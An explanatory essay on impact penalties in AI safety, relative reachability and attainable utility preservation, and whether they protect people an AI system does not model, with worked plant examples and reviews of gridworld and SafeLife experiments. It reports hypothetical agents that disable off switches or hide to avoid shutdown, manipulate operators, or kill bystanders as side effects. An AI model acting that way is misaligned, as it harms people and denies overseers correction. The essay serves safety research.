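# Impact penalties as protection for people an AI does not model

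## Why try to protect people without telling the machine about them?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's score when its actions change the world more than doing nothing would have. AI safety researchers proposed it to guard against accidents that nobody thought to forbid, because designers cannot list everything a machine should leave alone. The formulas for the two most developed versions, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, do not refer to human beings. It is therefore unclear whether such a penalty would keep people alive around a very capable system, particularly people whom the system does not represent at all.

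Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and its designers want as much product as possible. Its model of the plant includes how full each tank is, which gases are in the air of the production hall, and how much product leaves the line, but it doesn't include people. One of the reactions gives off a poisonous gas. A scrubber normally removes the gas, but it uses power that the production line could use. The system searches through the available settings and finds that output is highest with the scrubber off. It turns the scrubber off, gas fills the hall, and the people working there die.

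This case is easier to analyze with some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The *state* is the condition of the plant at one moment. An *action* is something the system can do to the plant, such as opening a valve. After each action, the system receives a *reward*, a number that grades the result. The *objective* is the quantity that the designers set the system to maximize, usually the total reward over time. An *optimizer* is any system that searches for the actions or designs that score highest on its objective. An optimizer's *world model* consists of the states it can tell apart and its predictions of how actions lead from one state to another.

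Real plant controllers already leave people out of their models. In the worked example of *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), the state is a temperature and a concentration, and the actions set the flow of coolant or the feed of a reactant. The reactor controller in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) only decides how far to open a valve, and its reward depends on how the concentration of a reactant compares with a reference value. The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) has 41 measurements and 12 variables to adjust, none of which represents people. Yokogawa (2023), a maker of industrial control equipment, announced that an ENEOS Materials chemical plant had adopted its reinforcement-learning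 controller after a field test in which it ran a distillation column for almost a year. A controller with one valve has few ways to hurt anyone. The system in the poisoned hall is hypothetical in its reach and the thoroughness of its search, but leaving people out of the model is ordinary engineering.

### Harm through indifference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces accidents of this kind to the agent's objective function. A function that covers one aspect of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" about the rest, and an agent that maximizes it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. Indifference here means only that the function's total is the same whether the workers live or die.

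Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (reproduced in Caplan 2016) that a machine that maximizes paperclips could hurt people without hating them, because it could make more paperclips by using their atoms. The optimizer in the chemical plant has even less reason to hurt the workers, since it has no use for their atoms. It harms them because they breathe the air that it has found a cheaper way to use.

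Deleting people from an AI's world model removes plans that target them, but not plans that kill them as a side effect. A toxic gas released by the AI would kill workers whether or not the model represented them. Deleting people may even make matters worse, because an AI that represented the workers could predict their deaths, and a designer could then penalize that prediction.

### Subtracting a penalty

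The deaths in the hall are a *side effect*, a change that the objective did not require, because the plant could have made nearly as much product with the scrubber on. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who proposed relative reachability, gave the standard toy example on the podcast AXRP. A robot crossing a room breaks a vase in its direct path, although it could have gone around.

Process engineers already handle known hazards by subtracting penalties from the reward. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that practitioners mostly enforce constraints this way. But an engineer has to think of a hazard before writing a penalty for it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a large environment contains many kinds of things an agent could break, and that nobody may be able to identify them all and assign a penalty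 to each.

An impact penalty does not need the list. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the form most proposals share, in which the system's score is the reward the designer specified minus a weight times the distance between the actual state and a *baseline*. The baseline is the state that would have followed from some default behavior, usually doing nothing. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are two ways to measure that distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant scores 100 points an hour with the scrubber off and 98 with it on, and that the penalty subtracts 5 points for fouling the air and nothing for running the scrubber. The deadly plan of turning the scrubber off now scores 95, so the optimizer leaves it on. If the penalty for fouling the air is only 1 point,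 the deadly plan scores 99 and the optimizer turns the scrubber off.

That calculation leaves out the number of people in the hall, so the penalty for changing the air is the same whether there are ten workers or a thousand. If the penalty saves them, it is because the change that would kill them happens to carry a high enough penalty.

A penalty on large changes may often protect people the AI does not model, because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a large disturbance is more likely to hurt them than to help. Lindner and colleagues therefore treated such a penalty as a coarse approximation of what people want left alone. Krakovna called work on side effects a minimalistic kind of value alignment. Human values are complicated and hard to write down, while "have little impact" might be easier to capture and might still rule out the worst catastrophes. But she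 doubted that a useful impact measure could be *value-agnostic*, meaning defined without any information about what people want.

Impact penalties may also be very sensitive to how the system represents the state, as Amodei and colleagues warned. In their example, a spinning fan can be described as either a constant feature of the room or a constant change in it. Similarly, if the world model records only the pressure of the air in the hall, the gas would barely change the state it represents.

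### Reasons to leave people out

A designer who fears for the workers could add them to the model. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the main arguments against doing so in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). By "human models" they meant models of human values and preferences, whether learned from what people state, do or approve of, and models that imitate other aspects of human thought or behavior. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.

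Kumar and Garrabrant first argued that audits are more informative when the system has no model of people. Suppose a system is built to design a mass transit network for a new city, and engineers test it on made-up cities and like its designs. If the system doesn't model people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it does, the design may look good because the system has fitted it to human approval, and the engineers are inspecting it with the same human judgment that the system has learned to satisfy. They compared this with a student who prepares from past tests instead of studying the material, which makes a high score weaker evidence of understanding. They conceded that some of the problem remains without human models, because engineers who keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that get past them.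 They considered that pressure weaker because it acts between versions of the system and not inside its own search.

The argument partly applies to the chemical plant. An optimizer with no model of safety inspectors cannot tailor the wording of its plan to them, so "scrubber off" would probably appear openly in the plan, but someone still has to read it and understand what the gas does.

Another worry is manipulation, because a good psychological model of people makes it easier to deceive operators, hide activity from them or break into secured systems. A system can use such a model to infer which mistakes people will make. Kumar and Garrabrant held that a system with accurate models of humans is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that uses those models against them.

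The remaining argument concerns bugs. Suppose a programming error flips the sign of the objective, so that the system minimizes what it should maximize. A system meant to solve puzzles would then be bad at puzzles, but a system whose objective was a detailed account of what people value would work toward the opposite. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that, whatever the chance of catastrophe from bugs, the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to reach them. They added that detailed simulations of people might be able to suffer, and that models of agents might give rise to unwanted agents inside the system, though they judged the added risk of such agents to be small.

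These are good reasons, I think a fair reader would grant, to hesitate before

 giving a powerful system a detailed model of people. They all concern a system that has information about people and uses it badly, however, and the poisoned hall is an accident of the opposite kind. Leaving people out of the model protects the workers from an optimizer that would trick them and does nothing about one that gasses them in passing. Some other safeguard has to cover that case, and it has to work without a description of the people it protects.

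Kumar and Garrabrant listed impact measures among existing work that needs no human model, along with research on systems that people can safely interrupt and on confining a system to a closed environment. They cautioned that impact measures make most sense for agents that operate directly in the real world, and that such agents probably need human models anyway. The plant controllers above count somewhat against this caveat, since they act on real valves and columns with no model of anyone, but they are narrow machines. The caveat looks right for agents with wide freedom of action in a world full of people, and most of the interest in impact penalties concerns agents of that sort.

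### What oversight would lose

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, took the other side in a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021. He agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, but his main objection was that a ban on human models also rules out human oversight of how the system reasons, which is a valuable safeguard.

The objection depends on what supervisors grade. If they grade only a system's results, the grades for a task in physics or engineering may contain little information about people. They can instead grade the reasoning that led to the results, which lets them catch a bad method before it does damage. But these grades reflect how people think and what they find acceptable, so a system that learns to satisfy them will also learn a good deal about people. Shah guessed that for physics such feedback would multiply the human information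 in the system by ten, a number he admitted to making up. For sales or marketing, where the task itself is about people, he thought it would add perhaps one percent.

The chemical plant shows what is lost without this feedback. A supervisor who reviewed the optimizer's reasoning would ask about the people in the hall, and every correction that followed would teach the system something about them. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a later paper, goes further in this direction and proposes modeling what human evaluators believe about a system's behavior to interpret their feedback more reliably.

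Garrabrant argued that using human models and doing without them carry different kinds of risk, and that researchers had neglected the second approach. He was satisfied with neither, and did not claim that doing without human models was likely to succeed. Since 2019, his main reason had become that harmless reasoning about people is hard to tell from harmful reasoning about them. He thought an overseer might more easily check that a system was not thinking about people at all. Shah still considered the oversight route far more likely to work.

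Shah also thought that a system confined to science and engineering might be the safer choice while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but much the more frightening one at far higher levels of ability. A system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including the people in it. If he is right, a powerful optimizer that starts without a model of people may develop one, and a safeguard has to work both before and after it does.

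### Labeled, unlabeled and unmodeled people

A person can stand in three different relations to a world model, and the case for an impact penalty differs in each.

If the model represents the workers and marks them as people, the designers can write an objective that refers to them, such as one that forbids any plan that exposes them to the gas. This is hard to do well and brings back the risks that Kumar and Garrabrant described, but it does not depend on an impact penalty.

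An *unlabeled person* appears in the model as one object among others. The plant's model might contain a warm object of about seventy kilograms that moves around the hall and sometimes turns a valve, without distinguishing it from objects like forklifts. Krakovna's test environments for relative reachability include a roughly similar case, in which a person waits at the end of a conveyor belt to eat a piece of sushi and the penalty has no term for the person's welfare. When an unlabeled person dies, the object in the model permanently stops moving. The penalty for that change may be similar to the penalty for wrecking the forklift, and it may not be large enough to deter the optimizer.

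A person is *unmodeled* if no part of the world model corresponds to them. The workers in the original example and a downwind neighbor whom no sensor detects are both unmodeled. Good engineering can also leave people unmodeled. Lindner and colleagues relayed advice from earlier work on low-impact AI against describing the world in too much detail, with the example of an online shop that forecasts demand better from broad aggregates than from a separate model of each customer. In such a model, a single customer could disappear and barely change a total.

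The death of an unmodeled person changes nothing that the optimizer can detect, so an impact penalty computed from its world model can't penalize the death itself. It can penalize only the other changes that accompany the death, such as changes to the gas in the air or the level in a tank. The penalty therefore protects unmodeled people only if those changes are reliably penalized enough to rule out actions that kill, even when the optimizer searches hard for plans with lower penalties.

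## How do the two penalties turn a change in the world into a number?

As a formula, the general form that Lindner and colleagues describe is roughly:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The *deviation measure* d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and λ (lambda) is the weight.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use an omelette to explain why they subtract a penalty instead of imposing a rule. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which can't be undone, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid it. Under a penalty, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from walking through a vase instead of around it does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. As with the scrubber, the drawback is that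 a deadly plan can still have the highest score if the reward for the task is large enough.

The choice of d matters too. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose penalty grows with the mass of waste it releases. The plant's controller would favor a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ does not help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the toxic reaction in place. Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) use less crude measures than mass, comparing what the agent could still bring about after its action with what it could have brought about otherwise.

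### What the result is compared with

Suppose a controller vents gas into the production hall at nine o'clock, and its designers calculate its penalty again at ten. With the *starting state baseline*, they compare the hall at ten with its state when they switched the controller on. This is simple, but it also counts changes the controller did not cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the paper that introduced AUP, gives the moving hands of a clock as an example.

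With the *inaction baseline*, the designers compare the hall at ten with how it would have been at ten if the controller had done nothing since the start. Changes that would have happened anyway appear on both sides and cancel out. The gas still counts, for as long as it keeps the hall different from how it would have been if the controller had done nothing.

Turner and colleagues proposed the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which leaves out only the controller's latest action. The penalty counts the gas once, at nine, when the controller releases it. At ten, the gas was already in the hall before the latest action, so it is part of the baseline and adds nothing to the penalty. Each of the three baselines creates bad incentives in some environments, but the stepwise baseline has become the usual choice for AUP.

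Both penalties require a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume a *no-op*, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that toy environments usually supply such an action but the real world does not. In a plant, doing nothing could mean holding every valve where it is or letting every valve spring back to its resting position, which could leave different gases in the hall.

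The stepwise baseline also needs a correction for delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent never pays for it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *inaction rollouts*. They simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and they compare the two futures. Where V is the value that the deviation measure gives to a state, they replace it with a weighted average over the simulated future:

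rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V now + γ × V one step later + γ² × V two steps later + …)

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, a loss that begins two steps later counts 81 percent as much as an immediate one. Turner and colleagues also simulate both futures, but they compare them at a single later moment. This is easier to compute but misses anything that happens afterward.

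### A plant with three states

A very small plant is enough to work out both penalties by hand. The example is invented for this purpose and appears in none of the papers. Its world model has three states:

- x: the air is clean and the person is alive.
- y: the air is foul and the person is dead.
- z: the air is clean and the person is dead.

The action "vent" leads from x to y. It also leads from z to y, because it fouls the air again. The action "filter" leads from y to z. The no-op never changes the state, and neither does venting into foul air or filtering clean air. No action leads back to x, since nothing revives the person.

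Here the model includes the person, but without a label. The state changes only when the controller acts, and it changes immediately, so all three baselines give the same result for a first action and rollouts make no difference. We calculate each penalty for venting at x, which kills the person.

### Counting the states that become harder to reach

The *reachability* R(x; y) measures how easily an agent can get from state x to state y. If the best available route takes N steps, the reachability is γ^N, where γ is the discount factor. When actions have uncertain outcomes, reachability is the average of γ^N under the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81. The current state has a reachability of 1, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), reachability is the highest achievable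 probability of ever reaching y.

The simplest penalty built on this idea is the *unreachability* measure, which equals 1 − R(current state; baseline state). It is high when the agent could not easily reach the state it would otherwise have been in. If the controller vents at x, the current state is y and the baseline is x. The controller can never get from y to x, so the measure is 1, its maximum.

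Krakovna and colleagues reject this measure because it is insensitive to the size of the damage. An agent that breaks one vase gets a penalty of 1, because it can never again reach the state in which every vase is whole, and it gets the same penalty if it breaks a hundred. Once a plan includes one irreversible change in a given step, the measure gives the agent no reason to limit the rest of the damage. An action that kills one worker would likewise get the same penalty as an action that kills the whole shift.

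*Relative reachability* looks at every state in the model instead of only the baseline:

RR = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

For each state s, the formula measures how much harder s has become to reach. If s has become easier to reach, the difference is negative, and the "max" replaces it with 0. The table applies this to venting at x.

| State to reach | Reachability after the no-op (from x) | Reachability after venting (from y) | Loss |
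|---|---|---|---|
| x: clean air, person alive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y: foul air, person dead | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| z: clean air, person dead | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1, so their average over the three states is 1/3. Almost all of the loss comes from the person's death. If the controller vents at z, where the person is already dead, the only loss is that clean air is now one step away, and RR is about 0.03. Without discounting, RR would be 0, because the controller can filter the air again.

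In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues work through a similar case with two vases, which an agent can break but not mend. The model has four states, because each vase can be whole or broken. Breaking one vase cuts the agent off from the two states in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted RR penalty is 2/4, or 1/2. Breaking both leaves one of the four states within reach, so the penalty rises to 3/4.

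RR becomes less sensitive as more vases break. Each vase the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − (1/2)^k. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, about 0.999 for ten, and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001. If the model represents people in the same way, each as either alive or dead, the first death adds half of the maximum penalty and the tenth adds almost nothing. The penalty for a hundred deaths is only about twice the penalty for one.

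The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other state. Krakovna and colleagues consider this feasible only for *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares. For anything larger, they suggest using a set of representative states. Someone would then have to choose those states, and a death would count toward the penalty only if they included states in which the person is alive.

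### Counting the goals that become easier or harder to achieve

AUP measures impact using goals instead of states. The designers choose a set of *auxiliary rewards*, which are goals the agent does not pursue, and the penalty measures how much each action changes the agent's ability to pursue them. This ability is the agent's "attainable utility", the most reward it could collect if it adopted such a goal.

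Turner and colleagues think of reward design as a process in which designers notice mistakes and correct the reward over several rounds. Until the reward is correct, the agent should not do anything that makes the correct goal unachievable. Nobody can write down that goal in advance, but many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and broken equipment interferes with every goal that needs the equipment. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of other goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if the designers never included it among them.

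The penalty is a sum of differences between *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) of a goal is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. An agent can learn Q-values by experience. After each action, it adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the best action it now knows of, and it moves its old estimate some way toward that sum. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for an action as

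penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary rewards of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

The formula takes the absolute value of each difference, so a gain counts as much as a loss. This version uses the stepwise baseline. Changing the baseline means changing the Q-value for the no-op (Turner, 2022, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*).

The size of a Q-value depends on arbitrary units. If a designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, the behavior that best serves each goal would stay the same, but the penalty would become ten times as large. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by a *scale*, which is usually the sum of all the Q-values for the no-op, and then multiply by λ:

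total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

In the experiments, finishing the task ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. It loses everything that the scale adds up, which makes the ratio exactly 1. Finishing the task also gives a reward of 1, so when λ was above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward and the agent never finished.

For the plant, let γ be 0.9 and let the controller collect each reward in the state it is in when it acts. Suppose the designers choose three auxiliary rewards. The first gives 1 per step when the air is clean, the second when it is foul, and the third when the person is alive. A reward of 1 in every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

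| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of the no-op at x | Q-value of venting at x | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Foul air | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Living person | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Sum | 28.1 | | 10.8 |

A controller with the clean-air goal would collect 10 by leaving everything alone. If it vented first, it would collect 1 in the current step, nothing in the next while it filtered the air, and 1 in every later step, for a discounted total of 9.1. For the foul-air goal, venting now instead of one step later raises the value from 8.1 to 9. For the living-person goal, venting leaves only the 1 that the controller collects before the person dies.

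The ratio is 10.8 / 28.1, or about 0.38. If the designers leave out the living-person goal, the changes add up to 1.8, the scale falls to 18.1, and the ratio drops to about 0.10. The controller still models the person and predicts the death correctly. But no remaining goal depends on the person, so the penalty covers only the change in the air, which the controller can reverse in one step.

That drop can decide whether the person lives. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 by default in their experiments, so the penalty for venting is about 0.26 with the living-person goal in the set and 0.07 without it. If venting once earns 0.1 more task reward than doing nothing, the penalty deters it only if the set includes that goal. To prevent the death without the living-person goal, the designers would have to raise λ slightly above 1.

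Finding a good value for the weight λ is difficult. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers lower λ until the agent starts to do useful work, so that they try the overcautious settings first. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of useful weights can be very small, so designers who lower λ in fixed steps might jump from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe.

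Designers who do not want to mention people can draw the auxiliary rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues did in their gridworlds. In the plant, a random reward would assign each of the three states a number between 0 and 1. On average, one draw in three would rate x highest, and only under such a draw can the person's death produce a large loss. Under any other draw, venting at x changes the Q-value by at most 0.9, which is about the effect of a one-step delay. Random rewards can protect the person without naming them, but only because the model has a separate state in which the person is alive, and only to the extent that the draws happen to rate that state highest.

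Assuming the best possible behavior afterwards can also make a penalty too small. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that its operators will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which gives a reward of 1 per step. With the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because an agent with that goal would disable the switch in the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch prevents the shutdown. Rollouts correct this by comparing the agent that disabled the switch with one that keeps doing nothing and is shut down.

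### Later versions of the formula

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) drops the scale and averages the change over the auxiliary rewards. The penalty for venting, before it is multiplied by λ, is then 3.6 when the living-person goal is in the set and 0.9 when it is not. The units differ from those of the earlier version, but leaving out that goal again reduces the penalty to about a quarter.

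Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to agents that cannot observe the whole state. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each state, and each auxiliary function assigns each state a score between 0 and 1. The penalty is the average change in the expected scores between the belief before the action and the belief after it. This version compares the scores themselves, not the rewards the agent could still collect, so a change the agent could easily reverse counts in full. Venting at x would incur a penalty of 1 whether or not the living-person goal is in the set, because the scores for clean and foul air both flip completely. Nayebi also sets the weights so that the penalty outranks the task reward, which removes much of the agent's flexibility to accept side effects in order to complete its task.

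### Losses and gains

RR is nearly a special case of AUP. Suppose AUP has one auxiliary reward for every state in the model, and each reward is 1 in its own state and 0 everywhere else. The agent's ability to collect that reward then depends on how easily it can reach the state, which is what RR measures. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent cannot reach the state again in the same episode. Without that condition, an agent that stays in z collects the reward for z at every step, for a total of 10, while reachability can never exceed 1. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by capping the Q-values at 1 when they imitate RR.

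The two penalties also differ in whether they count gains. After venting at x, the controller can reach y and z one step sooner than before. If RR counted those gains as well as the loss of x, the penalty would rise from 0.33 to about 0.40. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this choice is independent of the choice between states and goals, so designers can build an RR that counts every change or an AUP that counts only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the second design, with a penalty that averages only the negative changes in Q-values and uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

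A gain cannot cancel a loss in either RR or AUP, because both compare each state or goal separately before adding anything up. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent destroys a vase but gains an equally useful option elsewhere, its empowerment may stay the same, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would not count the loss of the vase. Under RR or AUP, a plan that kills someone and opens up many new possibilities is still penalized for whatever the death made unreachable.

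Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose a factory robot predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. It can pursue no goals once it is off but nearly all of them if it hides, so hiding raises its Q-values relative to the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would subtract nothing for hiding, and the operators might never get to correct the robot. A penalty on every change would subtract a lot. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld with an off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone. In his thesis, Turner attributes AUP's better test results to its baseline and its treatment of gains, and argues that RR with the same two choices would pass the same tests.

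This choice has a serious drawback for people near the machine. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a penalty on gains can get in the way of desirable changes. Suppose the plant also has someone else's leaking valve, and the gas will foul the hall and kill the person in the next step unless the controller closes it. Doing nothing now leads to y, and closing the valve leads to x. The three auxiliary goals change by the same amounts as before, with the signs reversed, so the penalty is again 10.8. The scale is lower, at 19.1, because it adds up what the goals are worth if the controller does nothing, which now ends in a death. The ratio is about 0.57, so AUP subtracts more for saving the person than it did for killing them. RR would subtract almost nothing for the rescue.

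## Are people spared when they are in the model but not marked as people?

The most direct evidence comes from a gridworld called Damage, one of five in which Turner and colleagues first tested AUP. A human paces from side to side across the agent's path to a goal square. If the agent moves into the human, the human disappears. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Neither the reward nor the penalty has a term for the human, who is just another object that can occupy a square.

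The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal or after 20 steps. Turner and colleagues kept a separate score, which the agent never observed, and subtracted 2 points from it if the agent hit the human. An agent scored 1 if it reached the goal without hitting the human, 0 if it stood still, and −1 if it hit the human on the way to the goal.

In each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 random auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. A learning agent then had 6,000 episodes to learn the Q-values. It moved at random for the first 4,000 and mostly took the action it currently rated best for the remaining 2,000. The weight λ was 0.67, and they averaged the learner's scores over 50 trials. Several other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld, and all of them except the RR agent computed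 their penalties from the learner's Q-values. The RR agent used a λ of 0.2.

A learner with no penalty went straight for the goal and hit the human. The AUP and RR agents reached the goal without touching the human. So did every altered version of AUP, including one with the starting state baseline, one with the inaction baseline, one that ignored gains and one without rollouts. Some of these versions failed in other gridworlds, such as the one with an off switch, so Damage is a fairly easy test. The human's disappearance is immediate, permanent and caused entirely by the agent, so it shows up under any of the baselines.

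### Why random goals protect the human

None of the 30 random goals concerns human welfare. Turner and colleagues reasoned that if the values of different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of goals before one resembled "don't have side effects". But five were enough, although their later paper ties that figure to a different gridworld, in which the agent can wedge a crate into a corner. They concluded that the values of most goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

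A simple count makes this less surprising. Suppose a small world contains one person, who is either present or gone for good, and everything else can vary in the same ways in both cases. Half of the states then include the person. A random goal has an even chance of rating one of those states highest, and an agent whose goal does so loses something when the person disappears. The chance that five random goals all rate a state without the person highest is 1 in 32. For thirty goals, it is about one in a billion. Goals that happen to depend on the person's presence are common, so the designers do not need one that resembles "leave the human alone".

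The penalty also has to stay low for ordinary movement, or the agent would never leave its starting square. Here Turner and colleagues proved a useful limit. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and a goal gives between 0 and 1 per step. The goal's value then differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

In the worst case, the agent collects no reward while undoing a change, then collects everything it would have collected anyway. With the discount factor of 0.996 from the Damage experiment, a goal is worth at most 250, and a change that the agent can undo in five steps alters that value by at most about 5. This limit doesn't apply to removing the human, because the agent can never undo that.

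### What the gridworld makes easy

The ordinary learner gained almost nothing by hitting the human. With a discount factor of 0.996, a reward that arrives two steps later is worth only 0.8 percent less. If a detour adds two steps, and we ignore the small penalties for the extra moves, an AUP penalty with a λ of 0.67 makes the detour worthwhile once the human's removal changes the total value of the auxiliary goals by about 1.2 percent. Damage therefore shows that a penalty can protect the human when sparing them barely reduces the reward, but not whether it would do so when sparing them meant losing half the reward.

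The test worlds are also tiny and deterministic. Each has dozens of states and a single side effect, which occurs immediately. The agent observes the whole state, including the human, so removing the human always changes something the agent can detect.

The agent learned how removing the human affects its auxiliary goals by removing the human, presumably many times, while it moved at random. This is harmless in a gridworld, but as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, AUP restrains only the behavior an agent ends up with, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. A plant controller would have to make those mistakes in a simulator, and the simulator would have to include workers who can die.

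### From dozens of states to billions

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley based a much harder test, SafeLife, on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that RR and AUP would need further research before anyone could apply them to large worlds that change on their own.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife the following year. In SafeLife, an agent walks around a grid and earns reward for building patterns of gray cells or destroying red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells, which do not affect the reward. The green cells resemble unlabeled people in that the agent can observe them but has no information that they matter. At the end of an episode, the experimenters compared the green cells with what would have been there if the agent had never interfered.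 Each pattern the agent disturbed added roughly 4 to its side effect score.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn the value of a goal that assigns each one an unrelated random number. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the experimenters used its observations to train a neural network that compresses each view of the grid into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could obtain, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty while the experimenters slowly raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

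| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

This is impressive for a method with no information about green cells, but much less so as protection for people, because even in the best case the agent did more than a quarter of the damage it would have done without a penalty. Turner and colleagues also tested a cruder penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting value. In two of the three tasks without random cells, this penalty protected the green cells better than AUP did, although the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random,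 the agent under the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

The experiment also makes it less clear why random goals work. More auxiliary rewards meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one auxiliary reward worked well and four or eight worked worse. Turner and colleagues did not know why. They suspected that the penalty term may partly help the agent learn its task, which would also explain why the agent sometimes earned more reward than the unpenalized one. When they replaced the trained network with a random formula, side effects fell by 48 percent in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others. These agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase as the number of training environments grew.

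Two of the limits that Turner and colleagues list matter especially for bystanders. An agent may have effects too distant to change its auxiliary values, and nobody had yet tested AUP in worlds the agent can only partly observe. Turner's 2022 thesis still bases its case for AUP on the small gridworlds and SafeLife. Researchers continue to use the formula. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the same sum of absolute differences with the same scale, and describes the auxiliary goals as a diverse set that the designer provides.

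### How much one death adds

A penalty may count a death but treat it as a small change. Undiscounted RR gives a penalty of 1 − (1/2)^n after n vases are broken, and the same formula holds for any independent yes-or-no features that the agent can lose for good, as long as every state has equal weight. The penalty for the first loss is therefore 0.5 whether the feature stands for an unbroken vase or a living person.

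The order matters because each loss adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. A death that follows ten broken vases adds about 0.0005, roughly a thousandth of what it would have added if the vases were still whole. So once a controller has permanently used up ten items in its normal work, the next death adds almost nothing to its penalty.

When features have more than two values, RR can penalize damage to an object more than the death of a person. If a crate can stand on any of 99 squares or be crushed, and the model describes the operator only as alive or dead, crushing the crate leaves one of its 100 possible conditions within reach. The penalty is 0.99, almost twice the penalty for killing the operator. RR measures how many distinct situations an object takes part in, so a designer who adds detail about crates raises the penalty for damaging them.

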